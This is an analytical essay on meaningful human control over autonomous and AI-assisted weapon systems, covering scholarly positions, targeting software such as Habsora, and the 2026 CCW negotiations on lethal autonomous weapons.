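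In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scholars, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) allow that the Dutch approach may have some use in deliberate targeting but call it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting. They argue that a state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, and that none of its agents can act on that duty once it has released a weapon that nobody can influence. The longer the weapon loiters, the more the situation may have changed since someone judged it safe to release. They also cite a 2019 statement in which the ICRC rejected control "in the wider loop" as an adequate account of what the law requires.

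Amoroso and Tamburrini list Ekelhof's 2018 article among the sources of the Dutch approach. This is a little unfair to her, because she wanted people to judge control across the whole targeting process, including execution, and never claimed that a decision to deploy was always sufficient.

Their alternative starts from what human control is for. It should catch errors before they become attacks on civilians, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions about life to a moral agent. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

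1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks on instructions from the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be acceptable for deliberate targeting, because people have already chosen the targets, and in places such as deserts or the high seas if no civilians are there. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences against incoming rockets. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were limited so tightly that the operator was in effect choosing the target.

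The weapon over the valley is at level 5. If people live there, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want someone to choose each target. Their answer for an uninhabited desert is less clear, because the setting suggests level 3, but they treat loitering as a strong reason for level 1 or 2.

They test the boundary on Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. An operator who identifies a line of tanks and fires a salvo at it has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but an operator who fires a missile to search a "kill box" for any tank has not. The early Brimstone worked only in this autonomous way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This is good evidence that a military found preset limits insufficient in a war fought among civilians,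 but much weaker evidence that such limits would be insufficient against tank columns in open country.

### Can limits set beforehand amount to control?

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, take the difficulty seriously but give more weight to planning. Their study, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, followed a two-day expert workshop that both Ekelhof and Moyes attended. The core problem they describe is the same as in the valley. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. In their view, the legal test is whether the user can be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and limit them as the law requires.

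People can meet that test partly by restricting the weapon's target types and the area and duration of its use, and partly by controlling the surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians. Boulanin and colleagues add human supervision, with the ability to intervene, where necessary.

An example with invented numbers shows how limits on time and area affect the danger to civilians. Suppose 40 heavy lorries an hour cross the valley, and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher. In half an hour 20 lorries pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 percent. In ten hours 400 pass, and the chance rises to about 33 percent. A larger area with more traffic also raises the chance. A commander who chooses half an hour has therefore made a real decision about the danger to civilians, even without seeing any of the lorries.

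The reply also has weaknesses. Its calculation requires someone to know the traffic and the error rate, and it assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas the software might misidentify one kind of trailer every time. An enemy can also move launchers into a town after the weapon is released. A working paper for the Geneva talks, *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), accepts that limits on task, time and area may reduce unpredictability, but only "to some extent". Boulanin and colleagues call for a combination of measures, so their study is not a general justification for weapons that people limit and then leave unsupervised.

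### What counts as one attack

Article 36 would keep the judgment closer to the use of force, and in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* it urged Britain to back its demand for control over each attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, ask whether people are supposed to control the technology or the wider situation in which forces use it. Moyes (2019), in *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*, later distinguished control by design, or how a system works in the abstract, from control in use. The distinction matters for the British and Australian schemes because careful testing may establish that a weapon recognizes launchers, but a commander cannot learn from it who is in the area at the time of an attack.

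A defender of the process view can answer that a commander who approves one weapon for one valley for three hours has judged an individual attack. Article 36's position is close to this. Its *Target profiles* (2020) describes a sensor-based weapon as working within an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement, and Moyes had already accepted limits on area and time as means of control. The dispute is therefore largely about how big the envelope may be. Few people would call it a single attack if fifty such weapons searched a province for a week on one approval. The case of one weapon in one valley is harder to classify, and neither side says how many hours or square kilometres would turn one attack into several.

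Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, doubts that current practice is a safe guide. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation in air defence have left operators with a minimal role in particular decisions to fire, and that militaries have thereby made a low standard seem normal. Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The American paper of 2018 treats such accidents chiefly as a reason for better training and procedures, while Bode and Watts also blame the role that the system leaves to its operators. Their objection also applies to Ekelhof's case of the F-16 pilot, because if distributed control means whatever militaries now do, it provides no standard for judging when they do too little.

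The process view can also be used to criticise existing practice. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), propose a framework for human oversight that covers the technology, the people working with it and the institutions above them, before, during and after deployment. Used as a checklist, the framework can show where oversight is missing as well as where it exists. For the weapon over the valley, it would show extensive oversight before release but almost none during deployment.

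### Do dynamic strikes kill more civilians?

If people judge targets worse in a hurry, dynamic strikes by crewed aircraft should harm more civilians than deliberate ones. Human Rights Watch found such a pattern in Afghanistan. In *"Troops in Contact"* (2008), it counted 35 airstrikes that killed civilians in 2006 and 2007, only two of them planned. Most of the others were rapid-response strikes, often in support of ground troops under attack.

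The figures leave out planned and unplanned strikes that killed no civilians, so they do not show the rate at which each kind of strike kills civilians. A fair comparison would also need similar targets in similar places. Aircraft supporting troops who are fighting in a village face worse conditions than aircraft attacking a compound that staff have watched for weeks, so haste is only one possible cause of the difference.

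The figures also do not apply directly to weapons without crews. A loitering weapon has no pilot who is at risk or has comrades under fire, and its designers could make it wait for a clearer view, but it also has nobody aboard who could notice the clinic.

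## AI-assisted targeting and the draft rules on human control, 2024 to November 2026

Ekelhof's argument relies on the long staff work that precedes a planned strike, and software now does part of that work. In 2018 she described Project Maven as a Pentagon effort to process drone video. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a broader programme that also searches satellite imagery and other intelligence, and detects, classifies and tracks objects. Maven still produces annotations for human analysts and does not fire weapons.

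Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds that software is used at every stage of the targeting cycle. Machine learning is best suited to finding possible targets, which requires comparing more data than analysts could read. Other programs match an object's signature to a known type of military equipment, and some reportedly rank targets. Quality control is harder to automate because someone has to judge whether a source is credible. No existing system runs the whole selection process. People still have a real choice to make in some cases, but in others they may have little to do except confirm the software's answer.

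Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests bombing targets in Gaza, is the best-known case. According to the press reports that Sari cites, it cross-references telephone, imagery and location data and passes its suggestions to intelligence analysts. Before raising an alert, it may check, for example, that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. This check covers only a small part of validation, because it can show that a telephone is in a building but not that its owner is a fighter or who else lives there.

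Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two international lawyers, examine such programs in a 2026 article on decision-support systems in the joint targeting cycle. The risks they discuss include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and the limits of corroboration by algorithm. If an analyst wrongly links a telephone to an enemy commander, location data and imagery may match perfectly on where the telephone is, but they will concern the wrong person. Dorsey and Bo also wrote in 2024 about the harm to civilians of leaving these systems unregulated.

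### How long people look at a planned target

The doctrine sets no minimum time for anyone to spend on a planned target, which mattered less when finding and studying targets was slow.

In a hypothetical example, a validation board that sits for eight hours and considers 40 targets has twelve minutes for each. If software lets analysts nominate 400 targets a day and the board's capacity stays the same, it has 72 seconds for each. All 400 strikes would still be deliberate under the doctrine's definition if the targets were listed before the day's orders went out. An officer handling a single unexpected convoy, a dynamic target, might spend more than 72 seconds on it.

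Staff can use faster software without rushing their review. If the software takes over the searching and filing, they could spend the time they save on doubtful cases, and a commander can cap the number of nominations. The software might also ease the shortage of prepared targets that Ekelhof described. But refilling the list quickly would restore the supply of planned targets without the months of study that made deliberate targeting reassuring.

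### What a weapon selects

Sari treats target selection as a series of filters, from the political choice of target sets to positive identification just before an attack. Dynamic targeting applies the same kinds of criteria in a shorter, less formal process.

A weapon could in principle carry out this whole sequence itself, but Sari considers that unrealistic for now because a deployed weapon lacks a headquarters' computing power and intelligence. The example usually suggested is the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition reportedly used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the munition developed or validated targets. At the other extreme, a missile fired at one known radar does not select a target, even if it uses its own sensor to improve its aim.

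The Harpy falls between these extremes. Sari concludes that even its selection of targets is not fully automated, because people have chosen the category of target and the area beforehand. This supports Ekelhof's claim that selection begins in planning. However, the tasks left to the weapon correspond "far more closely to the dynamic cycle than to the deliberate one". The weapon carries out the find and fix steps of a strike, and then a match replaces validation and approval.

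Sari's legal argument does more to undercut the process view. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

1. gathering information
2. assessing its reliability
3. deciding whether the object is a lawful target
4. settling which particular object is the target

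The duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so it cannot be fully met until someone or something has identified that person or object. When a weapon finds its own target, people cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon, although Sari reads the ICRC as holding that they must.

In the earlier example of a loitering weapon over a valley, staff have already determined that this type of missile launcher is a lawful target, and testers have presumably measured how reliably the software recognizes it. The weapon gathers the information about the particular vehicle and selects it. The legal test for civilian harm is whether it would be excessive in relation to the advantage of striking a military objective. Sari therefore argues that operators cannot complete that assessment at activation unless they have already verified the target, which means that an estimate for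 the whole valley comes too early.

A defender of the process view could argue from the word "feasible" that if nobody can reach the weapon after release, people did all they could before it. But a commander who chose that weapon when a similar one with a data link was available could have done more. The choice of weapon during planning then becomes part of the duty to verify. The argument also leaves open whether a machine may carry out any part of a legal duty addressed to people. The ICRC says that legal assessments may never pass to a machine, which is hard to reconcile with Sari's account unless a person can still intervene after launch.

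### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

Meanwhile, states in Geneva were arguing over the same word, "select". In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their group of experts to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) carried an agency report that 128 countries had agreed to it.

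Paragraph 25, quoted in Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator.

The paragraph also has an exclusion, which in the June 2026 draft covered a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". According to an unofficial, machine-generated UN transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the group understood a specific group in the final version to be one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. Under this reading, the exclusion does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it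 to attack.

The text therefore does not cover Ekelhof's F-16 strike, because staff chose the compound and the bomb flies to its coordinates. It covers the weapon over the valley, because staff chose only a type of launcher. It would also cover a Brimstone missile searching a "kill box" for any tank, but not a salvo of Brimstones fired at a line of tanks that the operator has identified.

The on-call version of the valley strike, in which analysts have followed three particular launchers there, is harder to classify. Staff have determined a specific group of targets, which points towards the weapon being excluded from the draft text, but it would attack any launcher of that type, including one from another brigade. In den Bosch said that a system's capabilities are what matter, so the text probably covers this weapon. To be sure that the text excluded it, staff would need a weapon that could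 tell those three launchers from others.

During the drafting, one delegation objected to a proposal to mention the moment of engagement in the exclusion. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegation thought the essential question was who determines the target. Once planners had done so, it argued, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". Ekelhof made much the same point about planned operations. Under the chair's reading, this argument justifies excluding a weapon only if the planners chose the actual target.

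### "Control and human judgment"

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that meet the definition. Under this draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, especially as they concern the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

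By the final session in September 2026, the chair had proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the order mattered to several delegations. Israel welcomed the change because the older wording, read as a single concept, might suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It preferred to allow for judgment exercised through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain warned that focusing on one point in a weapon's life would miss other important forms of control. Greece and Panama preferred the older wording but were willing to accept the new one.

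The same debate also covered when people must be able to act. One proposed phrase would have required that they remain able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh accepted indirect control but did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural". They disagreed about the steps of a strike from finding a target to engaging it, where a planned target has already had its main review but an unexpected one has not.

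The ICRC took a position between the process view and a demand for constant supervision. It told the United Nations meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". This is stricter than requiring a good planning process, which can still leave the user not knowing what the weapon will encounter. The ICRC considered all the listed measures necessary, whereas Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" might make safeguards optional.

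Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed two further measures in the September draft, under which only a human should be able to change the system's target and mission parameters, and it should be possible to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

The weapon over the valley would meet many of these conditions. Staff have limited its target type, area and hours, and it strikes once. People have assessed the legal position in advance, at least for launchers in general. Nobody can contact the weapon after release, so it may not meet the condition on deactivation unless a timer that ends its search is enough. If staff extended the search to a week and a whole province, a critic could object on the basis of the draft but could not cite a numerical limit. The ICRC acknowledged that the measures set no maximum area or time.

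The limits on targets also loosened during the drafting. Earlier versions confined autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC asked for this limit to be restored in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A missile launcher remains a military objective throughout the day, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then but an ordinary civilian bus by the time a weapon finds it. The limit would therefore suit targets that a weapon finds after launch, when a person's earlier judgment may be out of date. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubted that such weapons could avoid attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers.

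In den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed among its elements a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. At the United Nations, Türkiye had already interpreted the references to control and human judgment narrowly. It said that they created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase, and that a weapon could act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorized.

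### Programs that recommend targets

Under the draft text, a program such as Habsora is not an autonomous weapon system if a person decides on each attack, because the program only recommends targets. The text would therefore cover a loitering weapon that three staff sections had spent a week preparing to use, but not a list of 400 bombing targets that software had produced and an officer had approved in a little over a minute each. Existing law applies to both. The rules that states were drafting would thus largely leave out the unarmed software that Ekelhof warned about.

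The boundary is less clear when software feeds a weapon that acts without an operator. Drafts up to June 2026 referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that helps a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text refers instead to components "operating together". In the EJIL: Talk! post, Sari argues that this could include a looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere validates it and whichever weapon is best placed attacks. Some of those sensors and programs might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. In den Bosch said that the new words meant the same as the old ones. If he is right, a shared intelligence program would normally stay outside the definition even when its output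 reached an autonomous weapon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, endorse their text and decide by consensus how to continue. Support for going further had grown. Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries shared that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of a treaty.

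Some supporters of a treaty had reservations about the text. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained of important deletions and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view. The ICRC had asked in August for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. On 18 November, it warned that states must act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

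Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applied, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye did not want the experts' work to become a step towards a treaty. China and Britain called for a new mandate that states could agree on, but did not ask for a binding instrument at that meeting.

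*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final days in detail. Magnus Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said outside closed meetings. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

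States agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Any party can still block a binding protocol, and Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek rules elsewhere. The mandate does at least commit opponents of a treaty to work on some kind of instrument. States still have to decide whether a commander's limits on target type, area and time are enough once a weapon is searching for targets, or whether someone must still be able to stop it.
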